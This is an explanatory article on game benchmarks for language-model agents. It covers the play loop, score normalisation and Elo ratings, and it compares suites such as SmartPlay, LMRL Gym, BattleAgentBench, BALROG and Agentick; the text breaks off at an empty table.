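# Game benchmarks for language-model agents that mix puzzles, navigation and competitive play

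## Games as tests of language-model agents

A game benchmark for language-model agents is a set of games that researchers use to measure how well a large language model plans, keeps track of a changing situation and deals with other players. The games range from sliding-tile puzzles and mazes to chess, poker and video games. Researchers have long tested artificial intelligence with games. In the 2010s they trained separate programs to play Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II as well as strong human players or better, and each program learned its game through an enormous amount of practice. A language model usually gets no practice, so the benchmark measures how well it can use what it learned from text to choose one move after another.

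A suite is a set of games that researchers run under one protocol and report together. Many suites combine single-player games with games against an opponent. This makes their results hard to interpret, because a chess win means little without knowing who the opponent was, while solving a puzzle is the same achievement whoever else attempts it.

### The play loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a key or move a piece, so a program called a harness has to connect it to the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this sort as a language model plus a harness, whose work includes building prompts, processing answers and managing state.

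On each turn, the harness converts the current position into text or an image and sends it to the model with the rules, the available moves and sometimes a record of earlier turns. The harness extracts the move from the model's reply, and the game carries it out and produces a new position. The cycle repeats until the game ends or reaches a step limit, and one such run from the starting position is an episode. The harness also needs a rule for replies that contain no legal move, such as asking again, substituting a default move or declaring the game lost.

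Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the loop between agent and game in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. At step t the game is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action aₜ. The game then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and returns a reward rₜ, such as a point or a win. The agent may base its choice on the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ). In chess the observation can show nearly everything that matters, but in poker the opponent's cards are part of the state and not the observation. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it has the history only if the harness copies it into the prompt.

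*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a suite of 37 tasks on small grids. The standing instructions number six actions: 0 does nothing, 1 to 4 move the agent up, down, left and right, and 5 uses whatever is in front of it. In one episode, the agent stands near the western edge of a walled 11-by-11 grid and has to get through two locked doors to a goal. The harness sends a plain English description that lists a gold key one step ahead, a closed gold door three steps to the right, a red key, a red door, the goal and an empty inventory. The model may reason for two to four sentences and must then finish with a line in a fixed form. A good reply here ends with `ACTION: 1`. The harness reads the number, the game moves the agent up to the key, and the next message describes the grid from there. The episode lasts at most 200 steps.

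The same harness can instead send the grid as a block of characters, with # for a wall, a dot for open floor and G for the goal. Such choices can change a score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a suite of unfamiliar solo games, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 54.82 with one harness and 99.95 with another. A game score therefore measures the agent as a whole, and the model only indirectly.

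### Kinds of game

A solo puzzle has one player and a definite solution. In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Designers include such puzzles to test search, the ability to work through possible sequences of moves before committing to one.

In navigation games, such as mazes, the agent has to find a route. This is again mostly search when the whole map is visible. When the agent sees only the neighbouring cells, as in one of Agentick's tasks, it has to remember where it has been, and the game becomes a test of spatial memory.

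A contest is a game, such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The player has to predict an opponent's replies and, in games with hidden information, work out what the opponent holds or believes. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives hidden information as the reason for adding poker and the party game Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform on which Google has language models play one another. Decisions outside games are seldom made with the complete information that chess players have.

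In a cooperative game, the players share a result. In the video game Overcooked, for example, the players are cooks who work in one kitchen against the clock. An agent in such a game has to divide work with its partner and anticipate what the partner will do.

Some games do not fit neatly into one category. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-game suite built on Game Arena. In its bargaining game, the two players' interests conflict only in part. In its word-association game, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another, so players cooperate within teams and compete between them.

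The skill labels also call for some caution. Berseth calls Agentick's six categories diagnostic groupings and does not present them as a validated account of cognition. Plomecka and colleagues went further, having 15 researchers rate their games from 0 to 5 on six skills, including search and planning, spatial reasoning, and reasoning about other players' minds. The raters agreed fairly well (0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though some games had only three raters. Such ratings describe the skills that competent play ought to require, but a model that has seen thousands of annotated games in its training text may rely on other abilities.

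### Why suites mix them

The usual argument for mixing games is that skill at one game is a poor predictor of skill at another. Stockfish, a chess engine, beats every language model at chess but cannot navigate a maze. Language models are far more general, but their skills are also uneven. On Agentick, which scores random play as 0 and a strong reference program as 1, two groups of tasks had different winners. The language model GPT-5 mini led the tasks that require adapting to new rules, with a score of 0.437. On the tasks that involve other agents, it scored only 0.150, while a set of small networks that had learned each task from scratch scored 0.432.

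*GENSTRAT* (2026), however, offers evidence that strength does carry over, at least among related strategy games. It measured models on 50 computer-generated betting games and used the results to predict their strength on ten new games from the same generator, fixing the predictions before the matches began. Over 440 matches, the predicted and observed rankings correlated at 0.96, where 1 means the same order. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. But all the new games came from the same project's software, and a card game without betting is much closer to poker than a maze is. The result is therefore better evidence about how many strategy games a suite needs than about whether it can leave out puzzles and navigation.

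Games also have practical advantages over written questions. The rules determine who won or whether the player reached the exit, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. Google launched Game Arena in August 2025 with the post *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which said that models may have memorised the answers to fixed tests, that scores near 100% no longer separate good models from better ones, and that human judges bring in their own preferences.

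A game can keep supplying new test instances. In a puzzle or maze, a program generates the layout from a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice, so every agent can face the same new layout. In a contest, the opponent's moves create new situations, and the test gets harder as opponents improve. New instances don't remove every advantage from prior exposure. An agent facing a new chess position can still draw on the large amount of chess writing in its training text. Agentick's evaluation seeds are public, so a developer could prepare an agent on the exact layouts used in the evaluation.

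### Raw scores

A raw score is the result in the game's own terms. The simplest is success or failure, such as whether the agent reached the exit. A partial-progress score gives credit for an incomplete solution, such as three boxes out of five. Many games award points in units that have no meaning outside the game. Contests end in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, and the result may also include a margin, such as chips won.

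The choice of measure can change how agents compare with humans. GameWorld, a suite of 170 tasks in 34 browser games whose results Luo and colleagues reproduce, reports both progress and success. Its best agent made 41.9% progress but completed only 21.2% of the tasks, while a human novice reached 64.1% and 55.3%. The agent trails the novice by 22 percentage points on progress and 34 on success because it often makes progress on a task without finishing it. The novice was one person, so the human figures are only a rough guide. Partial credit is useful when almost every agent fails, since success rates of zero cannot separate them, but someone has to decide what counts as partial progress.

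### Absolute and relative results

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two basic kinds of evaluation, agent against task and agent against agent. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) applies the same distinction to game benchmarks for language models, where single-agent games measure an agent's absolute ability and multi-agent games compare agents with each other.

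Absolute results still need a common scale, because 35 points in one game and a 20% success rate in another do not add up to anything. The standard remedy is to rescale each raw score between a low and a high reference:

normalised score = (agent − low) / (high − low)

If a random player averages 10 points, a skilled human 60 and the agent 35, the agent's normalised score is (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.5. The random player and the human are the reference policies, and a strong program can take the human's place. An agent that beats the stronger reference scores above 1. The score is only as meaningful as the references. If the human had averaged 110, the same 35 points would give 0.25. Once the designers have fixed the references, an agent's score does not depend on which other agents take the test.

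A contest offers no such fixed points of its own. As *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes, performance in a multiplayer game depends on who the opponent is. One way round this is a fixed opponent, a scripted program or engine that plays the same way against every agent, so that the win rate works much like a puzzle score. Its weakness is that an agent that always wins, or always loses, reveals little more. The alternative is to let the agents play one another. They then form a pool, and a rating system turns their wins and losses into one number each. The best known is Elo, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts the score of player A against player B from their ratings R_A and R_B, counting a draw as half a win:

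expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1400 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After the game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. With the common step size of 32, if the higher-rated player loses, their rating falls by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the winner's rises by the same amount.

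Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes no prediction, so players rated 1600 in different pools need not be equally strong. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* avoided this problem for the board game Hex by setting the rating of perfect play to zero, which was possible because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Few games have a perfect player to measure against. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent's rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) observes that Elo ratings carry no information about tasks, since they are calculated from head-to-head results alone.

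A single rating also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Results that break this pattern are non-transitive. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues show the same problem among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

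### What the designers have to decide

The choice of games determines which abilities a suite tests, and Plomecka and colleagues want designers to choose games deliberately instead of using whatever is available. Designers then need instances of each game, ideally the same ones for every agent. In competitive games, this includes having each agent play from the same seats. On the standard board of Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, so a fair comparison has the two agents play the same seed twice and swap places.

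Agentick runs 25 episodes of each of its 37 tasks at each of four difficulty levels, which makes 3,700 episodes per agent. When agents play each other, the total grows faster as agents are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Google planned more than a hundred matches between every two models in Game Arena's chess ranking. Eight models form 28 pairs, so at that rate ranking them in one game would take more than 2,800 matches.

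Designers of contests must also choose the opponents, which can be a fixed program or a pool of rivals. Scoring comes last and depends on all the earlier design choices. A suite that includes a maze and a chess match produces a success rate for the maze and a rating for the chess, and its designers must decide whether to report the two separately or find a way to combine them into one number.

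## SmartPlay and LMRL Gym: early suites that mixed game types

Game suites from 2023 and 2024 combined game types in quite different ways, and later designers adopted much of what they did. SmartPlay and LMRL Gym, both from 2023, mix solo games with games against a scripted opponent. BattleAgentBench, from 2024, adds allies and enemies stage by stage, while BALROG, from the same year, has only solo games. The models originally tested are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing how each scoring method behaves.

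### SmartPlay: six games and nine capabilities

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *SmartPlay*, chose six games that make different demands on a language model:

- **Two-armed bandit.** The agent has 50 pulls on two slot machines with hidden odds and must work out which one pays better.
- **Rock-Paper-Scissors.** It plays 50 rounds against a program that picks each move with fixed, hidden probabilities.
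- **Tower of Hanoi.** It moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Messenger.** It carries a message across a grid to a goal, after working out from an obliquely worded manual which object is the message, which the goal and which the enemy.
- **Crafter.** It tries to survive in a two-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as making a stone pickaxe.
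- **Minecraft.** It only has to find a given type of landscape, such as a forest.

Rock-Paper-Scissors is nominally competitive, but this opponent never reacts to the agent. The best move is the same in every round, and finding it is much the same problem as finding the better slot machine.

Wu and colleagues then graded the games on nine capabilities: understanding long texts, reasoning, following rules, planning, generalisation, understanding odds, learning from interaction, recovering from mistakes and spatial reasoning. Each capability has three or four grades with written criteria. For planning, a game gets 1 if it needs fewer than five steps, 2 if five or more and 3 if the player must pursue several goals at once. The bandit gets 1, and Hanoi and Crafter get 3. Crafter gets the top grade on seven of the nine.

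The suite has three metrics. Reward is a game's original point system, kept for the four games that already had one. Completion rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, reported for Hanoi, Messenger and Minecraft. Since neither covers all six games, Wu and colleagues added a third, score, defined separately for each game. The last column of the table gives the normalised result of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where 1 is the human average.

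| Game | Definition of score | Episodes | Step limit | Human average | GPT-4, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Rounds in which the agent chose the better machine | 20 | 50 | 45 | 1.00 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Rounds in which it chose the best move against this opponent | 20 | 50 | 43 | 0.91 |
| Tower of Hanoi (3 disks) | Disks on the goal peg | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Messenger | The game's reward, with a minimum of −1 | 100 | 4 to 128 | 1 | 0.90 (level 1), 0.93 (level 2) |
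| Crafter | Achievements unlocked so far, added up over every step | 10 | 10,000 | 2,680 | 0.26 |
| Minecraft | 1 for finding the landscape, otherwise 0 | 20 | 200 | 1 | 0.61 |

The Crafter definition oddly keeps awarding points for past achievements. An agent that holds five achievements for 100 steps collects 500 points, and it collects 500 more if it survives another 100 steps without achieving anything new.

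The human reference scores come from only three players, all of whom knew the games well and some of whom helped create the suite. Each played Hanoi, Crafter and Minecraft once, the bandit game and Rock-Paper-Scissors three times, and each Messenger level five times. The Crafter figure of 2,680 is therefore based on three games.

Wu and colleagues normalise each score so that the lowest possible result is 0 and the human average is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.8 on the first Messenger level, where the lowest possible score is −1 and the human average is 1, so its normalised score is (0.8 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.90. The paper prints the numerator as human minus agent, which would give the human 0, but its published scores fit agent minus minimum.

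SmartPlay's normalised scores set 0 at the worst possible result, not at random play, and 1 at human performance, so an agent can score well above 0 by guessing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that picks moves at random chooses the best one in about 17 of 50 rounds, which normalises to 0.39. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.40, which is about the level of chance, not two-fifths of human skill. The open model Vicuna-13b scored 0.17, much worse than guessing.

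The games also differed in how well they separated models. On Minecraft, every model scored between 0.43 and 0.61, and Llama 2 13B matched GPT-4, a far stronger model. Hanoi was more informative. All the models could write out the solution from the starting position, but most went wrong after a few moves, once the disks were spread across all three pegs. Wu and colleagues suspect that such intermediate positions seldom appear in training text, and they take this as evidence that games are harder to memorise than fixed questions.

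### LMRL Gym: scores relative to the training data

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) instead designed *LMRL Gym* to compare methods of training language models by reinforcement learning, so each of its eight tasks comes with a dataset of recorded play for models to learn from. The results below come from the first version, released in November 2023; the machine-learning conference ICML published the suite in 2025.

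Five of LMRL Gym's tasks are games. In the maze, the agent moves towards a goal. In text navigation, it finds stale food in a house described in words and puts it in the fridge. The other three are Wordle, full games of chess, and chess endgames with only a few pieces left. The remaining tasks are conversations, such as selling a car, in which a second language model plays the other person.

The maze and text navigation tasks each have two versions, one of which leaves the agent's location out of the description. The layout stays the same, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of hiding the location. ILQL, the best training method on the maze, scored 99.9 with the location and 76.3 without it.

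The chess opponent is Stockfish, weakened to an Elo rating of 1200. Abdulhai and colleagues also used this weakened version to record the training games. Each agent plays 1,000 full games and 645 endgame positions. A winning move earns 1, any other legal move 0 and an illegal move −1. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode.

The normalised scale has three fixed points. The minimum return maps to 0, the average return in the dataset to 50, and the maximum return to 100. Between them the scale consists of two straight lines with different slopes:

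- Below the dataset average: score = 50 × (return − minimum) / (average − minimum)
- Above it: score = 50 + 50 × (return − average) / (maximum − average)

In Wordle, each wrong guess scores −1 and the player has six guesses, so the minimum is −6. The dataset average is −4.12. The maximum used for scoring is −1.94, the average of a strong scripted player, although a perfect return would be 0, for getting the word on the first guess. ILQL averaged −2.04, which is above the dataset average, so its score is 50 + 50 × (−2.04 + 4.12) / (−1.94 + 4.12), or 97.7. GPT-4, given only a prompt with examples, averaged −5.42, which is below the dataset average, so its score is 50 × (−5.42 + 6) / (−4.12 + 6), or 15.4.

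The same method gives misleading scores in chess. The minimum return is −401, the dataset average is 0.21 and the maximum is 1. An agent that makes only legal moves and loses every game has a return of 0, which converts to 50 × 401 / 401.21, or just under 50. The trained agents won no full games but scored between 42.9 and 48.0, so their scores mostly reflect how rarely they made illegal moves. GPT-4's return of −81.3 converts to about 40 on this scale, although the published table gives it 0.

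The endgames have a minimum of −1, so their scale is much more sensible. The best method won 88.4% of the endgame positions and scored 77.5.

LMRL Gym sets the dataset average at 50, which suits its purpose because readers can quickly see whether training has produced better play than the recorded games. The scale is less suited to comparing ready-made agents, because weaker recordings would have lowered the midpoint and given the same agent a higher score. Agentick's scale has no midpoint based on recorded games.

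### BattleAgentBench: more players at each level

In August 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, took one game, the tank game Battle City, and varied the number of players and their relations to one another. There are seven stages in three difficulty levels:

- **Level 1, one agent.** In stage 1 it drives to a base. In stage 2 it does the same among tanks that move and shoot at random.
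- **Level 2, two agents.** In stage 3 they work together to destroy an enemy base and defend their own. In stage 4 they fight each other.
- **Level 3, four or eight agents.** Stage 5 sets two teams of two against each other. Stage 6 has four single agents, any of whom may form a temporary alliance. Stage 7 has four teams of two, also with temporary alliances.

Wang and colleagues put the solo stages first to distinguish poor cooperation from poor driving. A model that cannot reach an undefended base will fail in a team even if it cooperates well.

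The score in the solo stages is forward distance, which is how much closer to the base the tank finishes than it started. Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced 13.7 units in stage 1 and 12.0 in stage 2, compared with 1.0 and 1.4 for random moves. Llama 3 8B finished further from the base than it started. From stage 3 on, the agent earns one point for each hit on a tank and five for each hit on a base. The agent is also meant to protect its own base in these stages, but defence earns no points, so an agent could in principle lose its base and still score well.

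Wang and colleagues used one small open model, Yi-1.5-9B, for the other players in every test. This keeps the opposition constant but weak, since Yi advanced only 1.9 units in each solo stage, barely more than a random driver. A high score in the competitive stages may therefore show little more than the ability to beat a poor driver. The later stages are also hard to compare with one another, because the number of players, the number of bases and the rules on alliances do not change one at a time.

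### BALROG: six solo games and one percentage

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, left opponents out and mentioned cooperative games such as Overcooked only as a possible extension. They took six existing games, several of them familiar enough that a model will have read about them:

- **BabyAI.** The agent follows short instructions on a grid, such as going to a blue ball and then picking up a grey key.
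- **Crafter.** This is the survival game that SmartPlay also uses.
- **TextWorld.** The agent explores a house through text alone.
- **Baba Is AI.** It solves 40 puzzles in which pushing word blocks changes the rules.
- **MiniHack.** It faces small mazes, fights and box puzzles built on the engine of NetHack.
- **NetHack.** It plays the full dungeon game, which people take years to master.

Every game gives a score from 0 to 100. In BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI, each episode scores either 0 or 100. Crafter's score is the percentage of achievements unlocked, and TextWorld's is the percentage of subtasks completed. NetHack's in-game points are a poor measure of progress, so Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to work out how much progress each dungeon level and experience level represents. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still reports NetHack results on this measure.

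The number of episodes varies by game, from 5 to 25 per task according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. BabyAI has 25 episodes for each of its five tasks, while NetHack, the longest and most variable game, has five in all.

Paglieri and colleagues' leaderboard ranks models by their average percentage across the games. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the text-only ranking with 32.64%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 32.34%. The standard errors were 1.93 and 1.49, so the gap is too small to show which model was better. No model solved any of the MiniHack box puzzles, and the best NetHack result, from OpenAI's o1-preview, was 1.57%. Knowledge of NetHack did not help much. Models that correctly described rotten food as dangerous kept dying from eating it.

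The field has advanced a lot since then. *AutoMem* (July 2026) takes its comparison scores from a leaderboard that by then included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The biggest change came in NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns.

That win can't be converted directly into a BALROG score. Under the original protocol, an agent sees its last 16 observations and chooses one action at a time. Astra wrote its own harness, kept notes in files, sent actions in batches and could consult the game's source code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) does use BALROG's NetHack harness, but it lets an agent play five episodes in a row on the same seed and keep a log between them. The list of MiniHack tasks also varies. The 2024 paper describes five kinds of task, Epoch AI counts four tasks, and *AutoMem*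 runs eight variants. A higher percentage in a later year may therefore partly reflect changes in the test.

### Choices that later suites inherited

The practice of choosing games by capability has lasted. Agentick groups its tasks this way, and Plomecka and colleagues turned the grading over to a panel of raters. The weakness appears when designers turn the grades into scores. SmartPlay's capability score is an average of the normalised game scores, weighted by degree:

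capability score = Σ (degree × normalised score) / Σ degree

SmartPlay's lowest degree for a capability is 1, even where the criterion reads "no spatial reasoning". The bandit, Rock-Paper-Scissors and Hanoi therefore make up three-tenths of the weight in the spatial reasoning score. If Messenger is counted once, at its second level, GPT-4 gets 0.70 for spatial reasoning, but 0.60 without the three non-spatial games. A lowest degree of 0 would fix this, but not the problem with Crafter, where a model can fail through bad planning, bad navigation or a misread manual, and the low score counts against all of those capabilities.

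The other lasting habit is to average the games with equal weight. This is simple, and it stops a game with many episodes from dominating the average, which is why Plomecka and colleagues also balance the games in their combined ranking. But equally weighted games can still affect the average very differently. BabyAI alone contributed 12.9 of GPT-4o's 32.34 points on BALROG. In NetHack, o1-preview nearly tripled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result, the most striking advance in the 2024 paper, yet a gain of that size raises a six-game average by less than 0.2 points.

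A failure outside the game can substantially change a model's average score. Google's interface blocked the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0 on TextWorld and averaged 21.00% overall. A TextWorld score of 40% would have raised its average to 27.7%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B.

Equal weights also make the average score depend on which games the designers count as separate. MiniHack and NetHack share an engine, monsters and items, so a third of the BALROG average comes from one family of games.

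## Agentick: every task scored against a reference program

SmartPlay compares an agent with three people, LMRL Gym compares it with recorded play, and BALROG averages raw percentages. Agentick, a suite from May 2026, scores all 37 of its tasks on the same scale. Each task comes with a program that solves it, called an oracle, and an agent's score shows how far it gets from random play towards the oracle's result. Five of the tasks involve other players, but these are also programs, so the same scale applies.

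### Tasks, levels and seeds

Every task takes place on a grid of squares and proceeds in turns. The developers sorted the tasks into six categories:

| Category | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8 | Finding the way out of a maze; visiting several goals by the shortest route |
| Planning | 9 | Sokoban; sliding-tile puzzles; finding keys for locked doors |
| Reasoning | 8 | Switching off a board of linked lights; colouring connected points so that no neighbours match |
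| Memory | 4 | Repeating a sequence of colours; exploring in fog |
| Generalisation | 3 | Working out a rule from demonstrations; a maze whose walls and controls change |
| Multi-agent | 5 | Escaping pursuers; herding sheep; pushing heavy boxes with partners |

The boundaries are loose. In one planning task the agent slides across ice until something stops it, which could as easily count as navigation.

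Each task has easy, medium, hard and expert levels. The catalogue in Agentick's *Tasks* lists grids five to eight squares across at the easy level and 20 or more at the expert level. Tasks also get harder in their own ways, such as more boxes in Sokoban and more dead ends in the maze.

Each of the 25 evaluation episodes per task and level has its own seed. A fixed formula computes the seeds from the task name and level, so all agents face the same layouts. Agentick reserves another 2,000 seeds per task and level for training, and its *Experiments* documentation prohibits training on the evaluation seeds. Compliance depends on trust, because entrants run the evaluation themselves and email in the results.

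Agentick has changed since its first version, so results from that version come from a slightly different test. The launch post gives a total of 3,800 episodes, which fits the 38 tasks of an earlier version.

### A puzzle, a maze and a chase

The grid with the gold and red doors, used earlier to illustrate the play loop, is a medium-level layout of the task KeyDoorPuzzle. The shortest route through its three rooms takes 13 moves plus any actions needed to open the doors, so an agent can wander a good deal and still succeed within the 200-step limit. From the hard level up, the agent also has to backtrack, for example by returning to a door after finding its key elsewhere.

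In MazeNavigation, the agent has to reach the exit of a program-generated maze, sometimes through locked doors. In a sample turn from the launch post, the model has walls to the north and west and a key two squares to the east. It moves right to get the key for the door that blocks the exit.

ChaseEvade is a pursuit game like Pac-Man in which the agent has to survive while enemies hunt it. The enemies come in four types (Chaser, Ambusher, Patrol and Erratic), and higher levels bring more enemies and more types. Another task, TagHunt, reverses the roles, so the agent has to catch fleeing targets, which get faster and more numerous.

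### The Oracle-Normalized Score

Agentick's scale, the Oracle-Normalized Score (ONS), is an ordinary normalised score calculated separately for each task and level. The random player's average return is the low reference, and the oracle's is the high one.

Suppose the random player averages 0.10 on medium mazes and the oracle averages 0.90. An agent that averages 0.30 then scores (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25, a quarter of the way from random play to the oracle. An agent that averages 0.02, worse than random, scores −0.10.

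Agentick sets the score for random play at 0, so an agent that guesses gets about 0 on every task. This avoids a problem in SmartPlay, where an agent could score 0.39 on Rock-Paper-Scissors by guessing.

An agent can score above 1, because nobody has shown that the oracles play as well as possible. One that averaged 1.00 on those mazes would score 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125. A coding model wrote all 37 oracles through rounds of refinement, according to the launch post for Agentick. They work through a programming interface that supplies exact positions and shortest paths. A typical key-and-door oracle walks to the nearest uncollected key and, once it has all the keys, walks to the goal. This route can be longer than necessary, so a better planner would beat the oracle where the rewards favour speed. An agent could also score above 1 in a chase if enemies caught it less often than they caught the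 oracle.

A weak oracle raises every agent's score on its task, just as a weak human reference would. An oracle can also be too strong. If the oracle for the fog task reads the whole grid, an agent that sees only the squares next to it may be unable to score 1. When oracles are written as ordinary code, researchers can read them and look for such faults.

Agentick's May 2026 results include scores above 1, but the rules on its *Leaderboard* page clip every score to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping removes the evidence that an agent can beat an oracle, and it changes the score of an agent that plays worse than random from −0.10 to 0.

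### Opponents as part of the task

The enemies in ChaseEvade follow fixed scripts, and so do the sheep, the fleeing targets and the partners who help push boxes. This lets Agentick score a chase like a maze. In the notation of the play loop, the game moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) after the agent's action aₜ. If an enemy also moves, the new state depends on its move b as well. But when a script picks b from the current state alone, the two steps fold into one:

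P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = Σ_b π(b | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, b)

π(b | sₜ) is the probability that the script chooses move b, and T is the game's rule for what happens after both have moved. Since π is the same for every agent, so is P. For the agent, the chase is a solo game in which parts of the world move towards it. The developers can run a random player and an oracle in it and use the ONS formula unchanged.

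Because Agentick scores every task against a reference program, a new agent needs to run only its own 3,700 episodes, and adding it cannot change other agents' results, as it could if agents were rated against each other in a pool.

The multi-agent score measures how well an agent plays against these particular scripted opponents. It doesn't predict which of two language models would beat the other, and none of the opponents adapt. Agentick lists this among its limits. An agent can also do better by learning a script's habits. The networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had plenty of opportunity to do this because each practised on a single task for two million steps. GPT-5 mini had no practice, so the networks' large lead over it on the multi-agent tasks may reflect practice against known opponents more than skill with other players.

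Competitive play is also a small part of the suite. Only ChaseEvade and TagHunt are outright chases, and together they make up one-fifteenth of the overall score.

### Results

The table shows the main results by category. A score of 1 would match the oracles.

| Agent | Navigation | Planning | Reasoning | Memory | Generalisation | Multi-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 250,000 examples | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.447 |
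| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 120,000 examples | 0.428 | 0.459 | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.357 | 0.246 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.150 | 0.309 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.250 | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.228 |

These agents were prepared very differently. The leader, Qwen3.5-4B, is a small open model that the developers fine-tuned on examples pairing a grid with the oracle's move in that position. It therefore learned to imitate the programs that define a score of 1, on the same 37 tasks. Fine-tuning nearly doubled its overall score and raised navigation from 0.223 to 0.568, but raised generalisation only from 0.327 to 0.350. Increasing the number of examples from 120,000 to 250,000 raised the other five categories by roughly 0.1 or more but did not improve generalisation.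 Copying the oracle seems to teach these tasks well without making the model much better at coping with changed rules.

The PPO entry consists of 148 networks, one for each task at each level, while GPT-5 mini handled the whole suite from a short description of each task. GPT-5 mini scored 0.022 higher than PPO, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37, so the order of the two is uncertain.

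The developers also compared three small commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini Flash-Lite model, on hard-level tasks. The ranking changed with the task. Haiku succeeded in 76% of episodes of a task about managing energy, compared with 12% for GPT-5 mini. All three solved nearly every episode of a task about combining scrolls to make a tool. None succeeded in any episode of five of the reasoning tasks, including the lights puzzle and the colouring puzzle.

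The developers took those zeros as a sign that prompting alone can't produce systematic search. That is hard to judge, because each reply could contain at most 100 tokens, about 75 English words. A model had to work out its move in the lights puzzle within that limit, and it began the next turn without any of its earlier reasoning.

Agentick did not test flagship models such as GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus or Gemini Pro, but it predicts that stronger models will do better. The GPT-5 mini run cost about $180, or roughly five cents an episode. The leaderboard takes new entries, so its order may have changed since the May 2026 table.

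### Reasoning before moving, and the format of the grid

Agentick has a harness that lets the model reason for a few sentences before it moves, and a plain one that asks for only the action number. The reasoning prompt technically contradicts itself, because it still includes the plain harness's instruction to reply with only the number.

The extra sentences greatly improved the Qwen models' scores. With the grid drawn in characters (ASCII), Qwen3.5-4B went from 0.023 to 0.228, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B went from 0.020 to 0.094. The developers report gains of three to ten times across all the models and formats they tried, but these multiples exaggerate the improvement because the starting scores are so close to random play. Qwen3.5-4B's absolute gain of 0.205 is more useful, and it moved the model from the bottom of the table to level with PPO after 500,000 steps of training (0.226).

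Neither harness sends the model any record of earlier turns, whereas the PPO networks saw the last four frames. This matters most for the memory category. In the fog task, a language model cannot know which corridors it has already tried. GPT-5 mini's 0.348 for memory therefore mostly measures how much of those tasks a player can do without remembering. The missing history can hurt in other categories too. The commercial models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so a model that returns to an earlier position may walk the same loop until time runs out.

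The format of the observation had a smaller effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 when the harness drew the grid in characters and 0.181 when it described the grid in prose. The developers suggest that a compact drawing suits spatial reasoning better than a wordy description. The prose version may also score lower because it leaves out information. In the two-door grid, it lists the goal as 11 steps to the agent's right, when the goal is eight columns across and three rows down, and it omits the walls between the rooms. The drawing shows both the goal's actual position and the walls.

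### Whether the levels are in the right order

Agentick's results can be used to check whether the levels its designers labeled "hard" are harder for the agents. The first row of the table gives mean success rates from the evaluation, and the other two rows come from periodic tests of the PPO networks during training.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
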